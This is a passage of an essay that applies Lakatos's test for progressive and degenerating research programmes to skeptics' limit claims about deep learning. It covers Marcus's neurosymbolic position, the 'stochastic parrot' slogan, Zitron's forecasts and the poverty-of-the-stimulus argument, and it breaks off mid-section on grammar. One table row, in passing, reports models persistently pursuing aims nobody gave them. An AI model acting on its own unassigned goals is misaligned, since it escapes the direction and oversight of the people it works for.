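# Are skeptical arguments about the limits of deep learning a degenerating research programme?

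## Limit claims and Lakatos's test for a failing line of research

Skepticism about deep learning is the view that neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and coding agents, will not gain certain abilities, or will not gain them merely by growing larger. Critics have held some version of this view since networks began to learn language, and the abilities they named have moved from grammar to coherent writing to reasoning. Some of their predictions failed, and they then revised their position. That alone does not discredit them, because physicists also revise theories after failed predictions, and some of the best theories in physics survived only because people were stubborn about them. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, worked out a test for telling fruitful stubbornness from unfruitful stubbornness. He called a line of work that passes *progressive*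 and one that fails *degenerating*.

### Networks, language models and scaling

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The input enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies that list by some of the parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as turning negative values into zero), and passes a new list to the next layer. "Deep" learning uses many layers. The parameters start out random. A training procedure then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, works out whether a small step up or down in each parameter would have reduced it, and takes that step. Engineers can't tell from the code what the finished network will be able to do, which is partly why informed people disagree about it in advance.

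A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "She locked the door and dropped the key into her", a decent model puts most of its probability on words like "bag" and "pocket" and almost none on "believes". If the model gave probability *p* to the token that followed, its penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous body of text. To write, the system picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further, on answers that people have rated or on problems with checkable solutions, and they may connect it to code or a proof checker. A system that combines a neural network with explicit symbolic tools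 like these is a *hybrid system*, which some writers call *neurosymbolic*.

*Scaling* means enlarging the network, its training data and the computing power spent on it. The average penalty falls fairly regularly as these grow. People dispute how much else improves as the penalty falls. According to the *scaling hypothesis*, general learning methods gain ever broader abilities as people scale them.

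A *limit claim* is a statement that a kind of AI system will not reach a named ability, or will not reach it by a named route such as scaling. A critic might claim, for example, that a network trained only on strings of words will learn which words tend to occur together but not how sentences are structured. It would then write "was" instead of "were" in "The letters that the lawyer sent to her client were late", where the verb has to agree with "letters", eight words back, despite the two singular nouns in between. A limit claim about coherence might be that larger models will write smoother sentences but never a coherent long story, so that a man who sold his house in chapter one will be cooking in its kitchen in chapter three. A limit claim about reasoning might be that a text predictor can reproduce solutions like those in its training data but will fail on a problem that takes many dependent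 steps and is unlike any in that data.

Whether a result refutes a limit claim depends partly on which route the claim rules out. If a hybrid system solves the many-step problems, that refutes the claim that no system built on a neural network would ever solve them, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that scaling would not.

### Why one failed prediction settles little

Lakatos thought that good scientists do not drop a theory as soon as a prediction fails, and that they are right not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus. If the earth travels round the sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus published in 1543, astronomers looked for this shift and did not find it. The shift is real but tiny, and instruments good enough to detect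 it arrived only by 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the earth travels round the sun.

The logic behind this is simple. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not by themselves entail anything about what an observer will see tonight. An astronomer has to add where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they move, and also how light behaves on its way through the air and the telescope. Write *H* for the laws, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ for the additions, and *O* for the observation that follows from all of them together:

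- If *H* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ, then *O*.
- *O* does not occur.
- So at least one of *H*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ is false.

The deduction does not single out *H*. Limit claims have the same structure. Suppose a critic holds that networks learn surface patterns and never rules, and that passing a certain exam requires the rules. It follows that networks will fail the exam. If one passes, the critic can give up the view about networks or decide that the exam was a poor test. The premise that a system cannot pass a given test without the ability in question is a *test assumption*. Much of the dispute over AI results is about premises of this type.

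Lakatos judged *research programmes* instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a *hard core*, the central claims that adherents refuse to give up when a prediction fails. They instead change the *protective belt*, the auxiliary assumptions that link the core to observations. This policy of sparing the core is the programme's *negative heuristic*.

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) uses an invented story to show how scientists can defend a theory against contrary evidence without simply being stubborn. A planet strays slightly from the path that Newton's theory predicts. Instead of giving up the theory, a Newtonian suggests that an unknown small planet is pulling on the first one. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing. The Newtonian then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust may be hiding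 the small planet, so they send up a satellite to look for the cloud. The satellite detects no cloud either, and the Newtonian now suspects the theory behind its instruments. No one questions gravitation. This defence is acceptable because each excuse is also a new prediction that astronomers can check, and it would become a discovery if they found the small planet or the cloud.

A real case from the same paper shows how long this can take. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and set about purifying them, with enough partial success to keep going, until one of the leading experimenters, Jean Stas, concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation. The error was in an unstated premise that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. The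 physicist Ernest Rutherford's school dropped that premise in the early twentieth century. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which behave alike in chemical reactions. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a reason to eliminate Prout's programme. The difficulty for anyone judging limit claims is that a measurement can be careful and correct, as this one was, and still not test what everyone takes it to test.

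A programme also needs what Lakatos calls a *positive heuristic*, a plan for which problems to take up and how to develop the protective belt. Without one, it can only patch anomalies as they arise. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed point-like sun. His own third law ruled that model out, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, then gave the bodies size (a mathematical difficulty that, on Lakatos's account, delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade), then spin, then the pull of the planets on one another. None of the early changes was a response to anomalous data. Newton knew that his first models were false and knew roughly what would replace them.

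### Two conditions for progress

Lakatos's two-part test, set out in *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), applies to a series of theories, each an amended version of the one before. The series is *theoretically* progressive if each new version predicts some previously unexpected fact, and *empirically* progressive if some of those extra predictions come true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise, whether because it stops predicting anything new or because its new predictions turn out false.

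Lakatos wanted each revision of a theory to add new, checkable content, as every step does in the story of the straying planet, but he required success only "intermittently". A skeptical programme about AI therefore does not need most of its predictions to succeed. Its revisions must keep making new testable predictions, and some of those must be confirmed.

An *ad hoc change*, by contrast, saves the core and predicts nothing further. In one of Lakatos's examples, all bodies are said to obey Newton's laws "except for seventeen anomalous ones". Redefining a word can also be an ad hoc change. If a network passes the exam and the critic answers that this was not *real* reasoning, without naming anything that a real reasoner could do and the network can't, the critic removes the contradiction by giving up some of the claim's content. If the critic instead answers that the network relied on familiar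 phrasing and will fail once the examiner rewords the questions, that is a new prediction and an honourable move, even if it proves wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes two wider uses of "ad hoc" by Elie Zahar, a philosopher who worked with Lakatos. Zahar also applied the term to a change whose new predictions nobody has yet confirmed, and to one that does not fit the spirit of the programme's heuristic. These uses are worth keeping separate from the narrow sense, because an untested prediction may still succeed and a change that fits the heuristic poorly may still be informative.

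Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a talk for BBC radio, gave the two examples that have been associated with the method ever since. One is Halley's comet. When Newton published, most people thought comets were warnings from an angry God, and a little-known theory of Kepler's had them moving in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets should travel in ellipses and return. Lakatos said that Edmond Halley, working from a short stretch of one comet's path, calculated that it would return in seventy-two years and predicted "to the minute" when and where people would see it. It returned after both men were dead. Lakatos embellished the story (the comet's orbit takes about seventy-six years, and nobody then could predict its return to the minute), but the embellishments hardly matter, because without Newton's theory there was no reason to expect the comet to return.

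His other case is Marxism. Marxists predicted that the working class would sink into absolute poverty, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised country, that socialist societies would see no revolutions, and that socialist states would have no conflicts of interest with one another. Lakatos called these predictions "bold and stunning", and they failed. Marxists explained the failures only after the events. They accounted for rising wages with a theory of imperialism, and they also explained why the revolution had come in backward Russia, the risings in Berlin and Budapest, Prague in 1968, and the split between Moscow and Beijing. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the programme failed in both ways, first by making novel predictions that proved false and later by making none.

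Lakatos was not a neutral judge of Soviet Marxism. He had been a Stalinist official in Hungary and then a prisoner of the same regime, and he wanted a criterion that would classify Soviet Marxism as degenerating. The example shows what degeneration looks like, but it is weaker as evidence that the test picks out bad programmes when nobody knows the answer beforehand.

### What counts as new

A research programme gets no credit for predicting what everyone expects. Lakatos required a new fact to be improbable, or even impossible, in the light of previous knowledge. In his example, predicting that the next swan will be white after seeing one white swan is no achievement. A *novel prediction* is one that neither rival programmes nor common opinion would make, so a forecast that is novel one year can be commonplace the next. A critic who says that the next language model will still make some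 mistakes is correct, but the prediction isn't novel because everyone else expects the same.

Taken strictly, though, the requirement excludes too much. Astronomers had known for decades that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists rightly count this as a triumph even though the fact was already known. Carrier's *On Novel Facts* describes how Lakatos first required unexpected facts and later also accepted known facts if the theory explained them in a new way. This made the test far too easy to pass, because almost any new theory redescribes almost everything.

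Zahar proposed an amendment in 1973 that was meant to end the wavering. Under it, even a known fact is novel with respect to a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem that the hypothesis was designed to solve. John Worrall, another philosopher in this group, turned the idea into a rule, which Carrier quotes: nobody may use the same fact twice, once to build a theory and again to support it. On Zahar's account, Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory because Einstein did not use it to build the theory.

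Alan Musgrave objected a year later that the amendment seems to make a theory's merit depend on its author's biography, so that two people with the same theory could deserve different ratings. Biographical facts of this kind are also hard to establish. Carrier finds that historians have traced Lavoisier's oxygen theory to burning sulphur and phosphorus, vanishing diamonds, effervescence, acids, the nature of gases, and the weight that metals gain on heating. Each version changes which facts Lavoisier "used", and so which facts support his theory.

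Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, proposes a fix that does not depend on the intentions of whoever proposed the theory. An observed fact *F* strongly confirms a theory *T* if *F* follows from *T* together with some other observed facts *E*, does not follow from *T* alone, and is logically independent of *E*. The slow shift in Mercury's orbit meets these conditions when *T* is general relativity and *E* is other observations of the solar system, whatever Einstein may have hoped for. Crupi compares this with a routine check in statistics, where researchers fit a model to one part of the data and test it on another. People who train neural networks do the same when they judge a network on examples that they kept out of its training.

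Zahar's amendment helps skeptics who make limit claims, and plausibly it is fair. A critic might argue from the structure of human language that networks should have trouble with a certain construction, then learn that engineers had recorded exactly this problem years before. The critic would get no credit for the earlier finding under the strict rule but would under Zahar's, because the argument did not draw on it. A critic who had started from the finding and built a theory of the limits of networks around it would get no credit for it under Zahar's rule either.

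### A verdict by degrees, over time and against rivals

Lakatos's test rarely gives a flat yes or no. He thought of theories as lying on a continuous scale, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most one can usually say about a bad case is that the programme does not look healthy now and seems unlikely to recover. Recovery is always possible. Lakatos wrote that a defeated programme needs only a new version with more content and a confirmation of some of that content, and he allowed that the wait might be long. He thought young programmes deserve lenient treatment because, as he said in the radio talk, they "may take decades before they get off the ground". Critics of the method have reasonably asked when the waiting is supposed to end.

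The verdict also depends on whether there is a better rival. By Lakatos's standard, a theory should be rejected only when a rival predicts facts that were improbable or forbidden on the old theory, explains what the old theory got right, and has had some of its extra predictions confirmed. For skepticism about deep learning, the natural rival is the scaling hypothesis, since the two predict opposite results on many of the same tests. But a rival may not always be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos seemed willing to let people abandon Marxism even if no better theory of capitalism's fate was available. Someone could likewise lose confidence in the skeptics' programme without accepting the scaling hypothesis.

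The first step in applying the test to limit claims is to decide which claims belong to the same programme. People disagreed about this in a recent dispute in physics. Modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, is a proposal to change the law of gravity at very low accelerations, so that galaxies need no unseen dark matter to hold them together. David Merritt applied Lakatos's criteria to MOND and found a progressive programme. Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, applied the same criteria and found little progress, and they doubted that the theories share enough of a hard core to be one programme at all. Skeptics about AI are at least as varied a group. If a linguist and a computer scientist hold different hard cores, one's failed prediction is no evidence that the other is patching a theory.

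Once the unit is fixed, the limit claims need to be recorded in a *register of claims*, a dated list of each claim's author, wording and outcome, and the result that would refute it. Lakatos thought it was not dishonest to stick with a degenerating programme, provided that the record stays public. The next step is to check whether each reply to a failed claim predicted anything new or only saved the core. The scaling hypothesis then has to go through the same procedure, including its own failed predictions and the excuses made for them.

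Duerr and Wolf caution that Lakatos's appraisal covers only how a programme has done so far. On his own account, it entails nothing about how likely the programme is to do well in future. Concluding from a poor record that the next limit claim is less likely to be true takes a further argument, which his method does not supply.

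## Choosing what to judge: one skeptical programme or several

Noam Chomsky, Gary Marcus, Emily Bender, Yann LeCun and Ed Zitron all doubt that enlarging today's language models will produce general intelligence, but people can reach that conclusion from largely unrelated premises. Lakatos's test applies to a series of theories with a common hard core, so this shared doubt is not enough reason to treat their failed predictions as the history of a single failing idea.

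### Five sources of doubt

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that children could not learn a language so fast, from so little speech, unless they were born with a universal grammar that rules out most conceivable languages. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, he and two co-authors objected that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". The core of Chomsky's argument is about people. It implies a limit on machines only if we also assume that a system without the innate grammar cannot master a human language, even from far more words than any child hears.

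In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn started from a different fact about minds. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts, and that the mind works on the parts according to how they fit together. They argued that a network that only associates patterns could have one of these thoughts without the other. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has turned a similar argument into advice for engineers. His *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) lists three ideas from older, symbolic AI as indispensable, including explicit operations over variables. The equation *y* = 2*x* is a simple case, since it holds for every number *x*, including those nobody has tried.

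Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, argued in 2020 that meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, so a system trained only on strings of words "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to predict their replies. It can pass for one of them in small talk. But when the other, chased by a bear, asks what to build out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea, because it has never met a bear or a stick. The argument doesn't cover models that learn from images or from acting in the world as well as from text.

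LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, is skeptical about language models but optimistic about deep learning. He helped to invent modern neural networks, but he objects to text prediction. He wants networks to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and to plan with what they have learned.

Zitron runs a public relations firm and has built a large audience with a newsletter and a podcast attacking the AI industry. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes the blogger Nick Heer's summary that Zitron has two major themes, the economic case for AI and its usefulness, and sees little prospect of either.

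### Looking for a common core

All five critics could agree that scaling language models will not be enough for general intelligence, but this claim is a poor candidate for a hard core. A programme's predictions follow from its core, whereas each of these critics derives this claim from something else. They would also have to give up different amounts if it turned out to be false. Marcus would lose much more than Chomsky, who could keep universal grammar as an account of how children learn, or LeCun, who could keep most of his views on learning from video and conclude that text contains more about the physical world than he had thought.

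Some skeptics want opposite results on grammar. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, describes the movement from the inside and distinguishes cognitive scientists from neuroscientists and linguists, and both from critics concerned with art, education or society. Riley says the neuroscientists and linguists, among them Tom McCoy, Ev Fedorenko and Kyle Mahowald, look forward to "dancing upon the grave" of Chomsky's universal grammar. If a network learned grammar with no innate help, that would be evidence against Chomsky's theory and for these skeptics' own view.

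The critics don't share a positive heuristic either, because their views on what to build can't fit into a single research plan. Marcus tells engineers to combine neural networks with symbolic tools, but Scientific American reports that LeCun has called such approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

Many of these critics share an assumption in the protective belt, that if a current model fails at some task, larger models of the same kind will fail too. This assumption matters because it could prove wrong for all of them at once. But a critic can drop it and keep the core, so sharing it does not make them one programme.

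### Seven claims in one phrase

Slogans make it easy to overlook such differences. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings together bits of language by probability, without reference to meaning. By 2026 people were using it to make at least seven different claims.

| Claim about language models | What would count against it | Standing in 2026 |
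|---|---|---|
| They only reproduce how often words followed one another in the training data | Sensible text in contexts that the data never contained | Refuted |
| They lack the internal operations that make up reasoning | Depends on which operations the critic names | Testable only when the critic names them |
| They learn surface patterns that break down on unfamiliar problems | Reliable success on unfamiliar problems | Badly weakened, not least by results in research mathematics |
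| They cannot revise beliefs, because their parameters stay fixed after training | Correct use of new information from the conversation | Refuted, unless only a change of parameters counts as revision |
| They cannot reason, because reasoners must answer to others for what they say | No result about ability | Unaffected by progress |
| They have no goals of their own | Persistent pursuit of aims that nobody gave them | Refuted as an observation, though a critic can still define "goal" to exclude them |
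| They lack consciousness or some other non-physical ingredient of thought | No result about ability | Unfalsifiable by performance |

The claim about word frequencies fairly described older programs, which stored counts of short word sequences and looked them up. A modern language model also works from a limited stretch of preceding text, but it cannot be looking up counts, because nearly every long passage it receives is new. The claim about surface patterns is the most useful for a register, because it can be used to predict where failures should appear. The claims about accountability and consciousness may be true and important, but they are not limit claims, because they are compatible with any level of performance.

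Someone who has lost the argument about word frequencies can keep saying "stochastic parrot" but now mean that the model is not accountable for its words. The phrase doesn't show that its meaning has changed, and the speaker may not have noticed. Even Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, have since diverged in their views. Bender has co-written a book that treats language models as little more than autocomplete, while Mitchell has warned against fully autonomous agents partly because of what they can do.

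### Why predictions about money need their own record

Zitron's predictions fail often and memorably, which makes them attractive to anyone building a case against skeptics. The programmer Dan Luu's 2026 review, *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, begins with a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 Meta's revenue rose by 22 percent, Microsoft's by 17 percent and that of Google's parent company by 15 percent. Zitron also thought Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should be fired for it, but Gemini reached 750 million. Tsai's post includes two more examples from Luu's review. Zitron found it implausible that the coding company Cursor could sell for as much as $10 billion, and it sold for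 $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to pop by the second quarter of 2026.

None of this reveals much about what a neural network can learn. As Luu points out, if OpenAI and Anthropic both became worthless, the abilities of existing models would still change society, and only who got rich would differ. An economic prediction can even come true *because* the technology works. A commenter quoted by Tsai agrees with Zitron's doubts about OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, arguing that customers will move much of their work to cheaper open models. That argument works only if the cheaper models are good. If it is right and the companies collapse, a register that mixed predictions about money with predictions about ability would count the collapse as a success for skepticism about what AI can do.

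Zitron also makes claims about ability. simianwords, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes him as seeing "no signs" in 2024 that the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, could do significantly more than it already did. This is a limit claim, though a vague one, so it belongs in the register. His January 2026 statement, quoted by Luu, that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago" does not belong there, because it is a false report about the past rather than a prediction. It is doubtful that any research programme stands behind these claims. Luu describes Zitron's writing as a series of disconnected statements that contradict one another, and if that is fair, his claims lack the core of a research programme and therefore have no protective belt either.

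### How to write down a core and a belt

People usually apply Lakatos's vocabulary loosely, but *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) applies it with some care. The paper defends the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. The programme's core is, in substance, that the brain's computations, representations and ways of learning are best understood by modelling them in networks, each defined by its architecture, training data, objective and learning rule. All more specific claims belong to the belt, such as the hypothesis that one particular kind of network is a good model of human vision.

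Doerig and colleagues then list the changes to the belt in order, including setbacks. Early models of vision passed signals in one direction only, which matched neither the anatomy of the brain nor the later part of its response to an image. Adding feedback connections improved the match. Early models also needed huge numbers of labelled pictures, which animals don't get, but networks trained without labels matched the brain about as well. Some revisions led to new facts. In one study, researchers used a network to map visual properties of objects, and found that cells in a region of the monkey brain with no known speciality responded along the axes of that map. Based on this record, Doerig and colleagues call failures "signposts, not roadblocks" and judge the programme highly progressive. They are judging their own field, though they also report that better performance on engineering tasks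 had stopped bringing a better match to the brain.

Doerig and colleagues' treatment of symbols is less satisfactory. Critics say that networks do not compute with symbols as people do, and Doerig and colleagues answer that networks can in principle implement any symbolic system, so no result about symbols could count against them. Fodor and Pylyshyn protected the classical theory in the same way. They allowed that a network might be wired to carry out symbolic operations, but said that it would then merely implement the classical theory. If a network turns out to manipulate symbols, both sides can therefore claim it as support. A usable statement of a programme's core must list the results it rules out.

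### Marcus's position as a worked example

Marcus is the best test case among the skeptics because he has published a core position, kept to it for many years and attached a plan to it. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) says his "strongest, most central" claim is that AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2", a language model OpenAI released in 2019, unless they represent the world in detailed, structured internal models and reason over them. Otherwise, he argues, they will get some things right without understanding what is going on, and be unreliable whenever circumstances depart from their training data.

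Taken alone, this does not say that scaling will fail. A big enough network might form such internal models by itself, and Marcus's condition would then be met. His case against scaling needs a second premise, and so the core is best written in two sentences:

- Reliable general intelligence requires explicit operations over variables, applied to structured internal models of the world.
- Neural networks do not acquire these merely through scaling, so designers have to build them in.

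The second sentence belongs in the core because Marcus's practical advice depends on it. Moving it to the belt would make the core much harder to refute, but the core would then survive even if everything he argues against succeeded, so it would not be worth defending.

The simplest evidence for the core is an experiment that Marcus first described in 1998. A small network is trained to return binary numbers unchanged, but it sees only even numbers, which end in 0. It learns to copy these and even numbers it has not seen, such as 1110. Given 1111, it typically returns 1110. A person sees at once that every digit follows the same rule. The network adjusts the connections to each output digit separately, and the last output was 0 in every example, so it keeps producing 0. The limit is real for this kind of network. Applying it to language models requires a further assumption, which is doubtful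 because transformers use the same parameters at every position in a text.

That assumption is part of the belt, as are the tests Marcus uses to detect missing world models. In the 2020 paper, GPT-2 continues a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's by placing them "at my mom's house". Told that six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, it gives the total as seventeen. In a 2022 post, Marcus added three ways scaling might run out: there might be too little data, there might be too little computing power, or some important tasks might not improve with size. For the last, he cited a test of implied meaning, where "I wore gloves" is the answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the best model scored 80.6 percent. Each of these could prove wrong without affecting the core.

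The positive heuristic has four steps: build hybrid systems, give them large stores of partly abstract and causal knowledge, make them reason with it, and have them maintain models of the people, objects and events around them. Researchers can work through these steps without waiting for an anomaly to prompt the next one, as Newton did with his sequence of planetary models. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes networks as handling pattern recognition while classical techniques help with planning and reasoning.

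The core therefore rules out a network that reasons reliably about unfamiliar situations with neither built-in symbolic machinery nor access to symbolic tools. A hybrid system's success would not refute the core, and its failure wouldn't either, because Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, claim only that the hybrid approach is likely necessary and say that it isn't sufficient.

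It is unclear what counts as a "hybrid". Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" and leave open whether attaching a Python interpreter counts in the same way as attaching a logic solver. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus counts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a hybrid because it has a 3,167-line file of conventional code at its centre, much of it nested if-then rules. He concludes that the first of his four steps has happened. But every publicly available chatbot has ordinary code around it, if only to filter its output. If that is enough to make a system a hybrid, the claim that only hybrids will succeed excludes almost nothing. The 2020 paper suggests a stricter reading, since its criticism of GPT-2 was about what the system itself represents and reasons over. On that reading, the claim can be tested by switching off the tools and checking whether the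 network can still solve the problems.

Some evidence also bears directly on the core. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes modern networks that have three properties researchers had long taken as signs of symbol processing in people. One is the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways, as when an image generator puts a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Marcus could reply that the networks have acquired something like symbols, but he would then be giving up the second sentence of the core. If he said instead that these properties never required symbols, he would be giving up a test assumption his side has relied on for decades.

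### Rules for the register

Each entry in the register should quote the claim exactly and name the approach it rules out. The compiler should write down what result would refute the claim before looking up the outcome. Bender and Koller's 2020 paper contains a good example. They wrote that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", a model trained only to predict text. A pure language model that reliably completes such sums would refute this, but a chatbot with a calculator would not. Marcus's 2022 prediction that scaling will not reach artificial general intelligence cannot be settled until someone defines that term.

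The date of a claim should come from the original text, not from memory. In Fortune (2025), Marcus writes that he first warned in March 2022 that scaling could not last. But his 2020 paper had already called for "a more fundamental rethink" than larger data sets. The 2022 claim is about when the gains from scaling would end, and the 2020 claim is about what scaling could never supply, so they need separate entries.

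Some statements do not belong in the register. Luu left out Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because a company that spends more than it earns can hardly do anything else. Critics who only dispute how fast AI will change society, or who correctly point out a flaw in a current model, are not making limit claims. The blogger davegoldblatt had two AI models score 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's posts as of March 2026. They rated Marcus more right than wrong, and most accurate on specific technical criticisms. But the claims also cover companies and the state of the industry, so the total is weak evidence of how often his limit claims hold.

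A record of predictions has to include the correct ones as well as the failures. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects forecasts by AI optimists and sorts them into "falsified" and "open". It has no category for forecasts that came true, so anyone's record would look terrible there. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* is better because it counts successes too. It gathers forecasts made on Hacker News since 2008, and 41 percent of the 5,807 that had come due and been graded by late November 2026 came true cleanly.

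Unlike a forecast with a deadline, a claim that no network will ever do something can be refuted at any time but never finally confirmed. Refuted claims therefore accumulate while the surviving ones stay open. An entry for a surviving claim should state how long it has held and whether anyone has seriously tried to refute it. Five years of survival is a success of a kind if people have made determined attempts to refute the claim, but not if nobody has tested it.

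### Merging and splitting

Suppose that a linguist says in 2019 that networks will not master grammar, a psychologist says in 2022 that they will not reason, and an engineer says in 2025 that they will not plan. All three turn out wrong. Each critic made one prediction from a separate core, and on Lakatos's view one failed prediction settles little. But a register that treats them as one programme will show a retreat from grammar to reasoning to planning, with a failed prediction at each stage. That looks like degeneration, even though none of the critics retreated.

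Suppose a single critic made all three claims from the same core, each in response to the failure of the last. If the register lists them as separate programmes because grammar, reasoning and planning are different abilities, it will show three programmes with one failure each and hide a real retreat. Critics can also hide a retreat by presenting each revision as a new concern.

It is reasonable to treat two claims as part of the same programme when they rest on the same core and the later one comes from the same author or relies on the earlier author's argument. A shared slogan or opponent is not enough. People who borrow an argument also take on its record. Where the grouping is unclear, it is worth testing the claims both together and separately. If the verdict changes, it reflects the grouping more than the evidence.

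By this rule there are at least four programmes to judge. The first is Chomsky's. The second is that of Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus, whose views are close enough to judge together, provided that the register separates claims about human minds from claims about machines. The third is Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, excluding versions of the parrot claim that no performance could refute. The fourth is LeCun's, a rival within deep learning whose failed predictions about language models are not evidence against neural networks. Zitron's claims about AI's abilities can go in the register under his own name, but his predictions about money belong in a separate register.

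## The record on grammar

Today's language models almost always write grammatical English, so anyone who predicted that they never would was wrong. But very few critics made that prediction outright. This weakens the charge that skeptics retreat from one failed prediction to the next, because grammar is supposed to be the first of those failures.

### What critics said in advance

Language models capture syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), the Berkeley psychologist Piantadosi calls this "a success many have persistently claimed was impossible", without naming any of them in that passage.

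In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, with the same words in reverse order. Nobody had ever said either, so he wrote that any statistical model would rule out both as equally "remote" from English. Hao (2025) points out in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success* that most language models in fact give the first sentence a higher probability. Hao adds that Chomsky had in mind a caricature of a statistical model, one that counts how often each whole sentence has occurred and so gives every new sentence a probability of zero. Hao reads Chomsky's point as being that a statistical learner needs some way of generalising beyond what it has seen, which is correct, and every neural network has one.

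In 1968 Chomsky wrote that the structures computational methods could realise were "simply not those that must be postulated to underlie the use of language". This is again a claim about people, not about the limits of machines.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's followers did have an argument that implies a limit on machines, at least in its strongest form. It is the case for universal grammar from the little speech that children hear, known as the poverty of the stimulus. Hao sets it out in a version by the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, which runs roughly as follows:

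1. Children learn their first language either from data alone or with innate help.
2. A child who learned from data alone could never learn anything for which the data lacked the crucial evidence.
3. Children do learn such things.
4. So children have innate help.

The standard illustration is how children form questions. "The boy is happy" becomes "Is the boy happy?", and either of two rules would explain this. One moves the first "is" to the front, and the other moves the "is" of the main clause. They give different results only for longer sentences such as "The boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", where moving the first "is" produces "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Supporters of the argument say children hear too few questions of this kind to choose between the rules. Yet *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (Chesi, 2025) describes a 1987 experiment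 by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama in which children aged three to five never made that error.

All three premises are open to dispute. Hao doubts that "data or innate help" is a real choice, because a network's architecture already favours some patterns and a child with innate help still learns from data. Other critics think children hear more of the crucial evidence than the argument assumes. Language models are relevant mainly to the second premise. If a network with no built-in grammar learns a rule from text, either the text contained the crucial evidence or the network didn't need it.

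Chesi, a linguist in the generative tradition that Chomsky founded, distinguishes a stronger and a weaker version of the argument. In the stronger version, no amount of data would be enough. This version draws on E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that a learner who encounters only correct sentences cannot be sure of finding the right grammar, even for quite simple families of infinite languages. If the learner guesses a grammar that permits too much, no correct sentence will ever contradict it. But a learner that uses probabilities can avoid this problem, because an overly permissive grammar gives some of its probability to sentences that never occur, and so fits the actual ones less well. Piantadosi cites later mathematical work showing that such a learner can recover the right grammar from correct sentences alone.

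The weak version is that learning from data alone would take an unreasonable amount of data. Only the strong version includes the assumption that turns Chomsky's view of children into a claim about the limits of machines.

### Agreement and minimal pairs

When Chesi tried the question-forming task on ChatGPT in May 2023, it put the correct "is" at the front of the question. Hao points out that this shows little, because a learner might front the wrong "is" if it formed questions by moving words around, but a text predictor doesn't move words, and such garbled questions hardly ever occur in its training data. Subject-verb agreement is a fairer test, because in a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" the noun nearest the verb is singular, but the verb must be plural.

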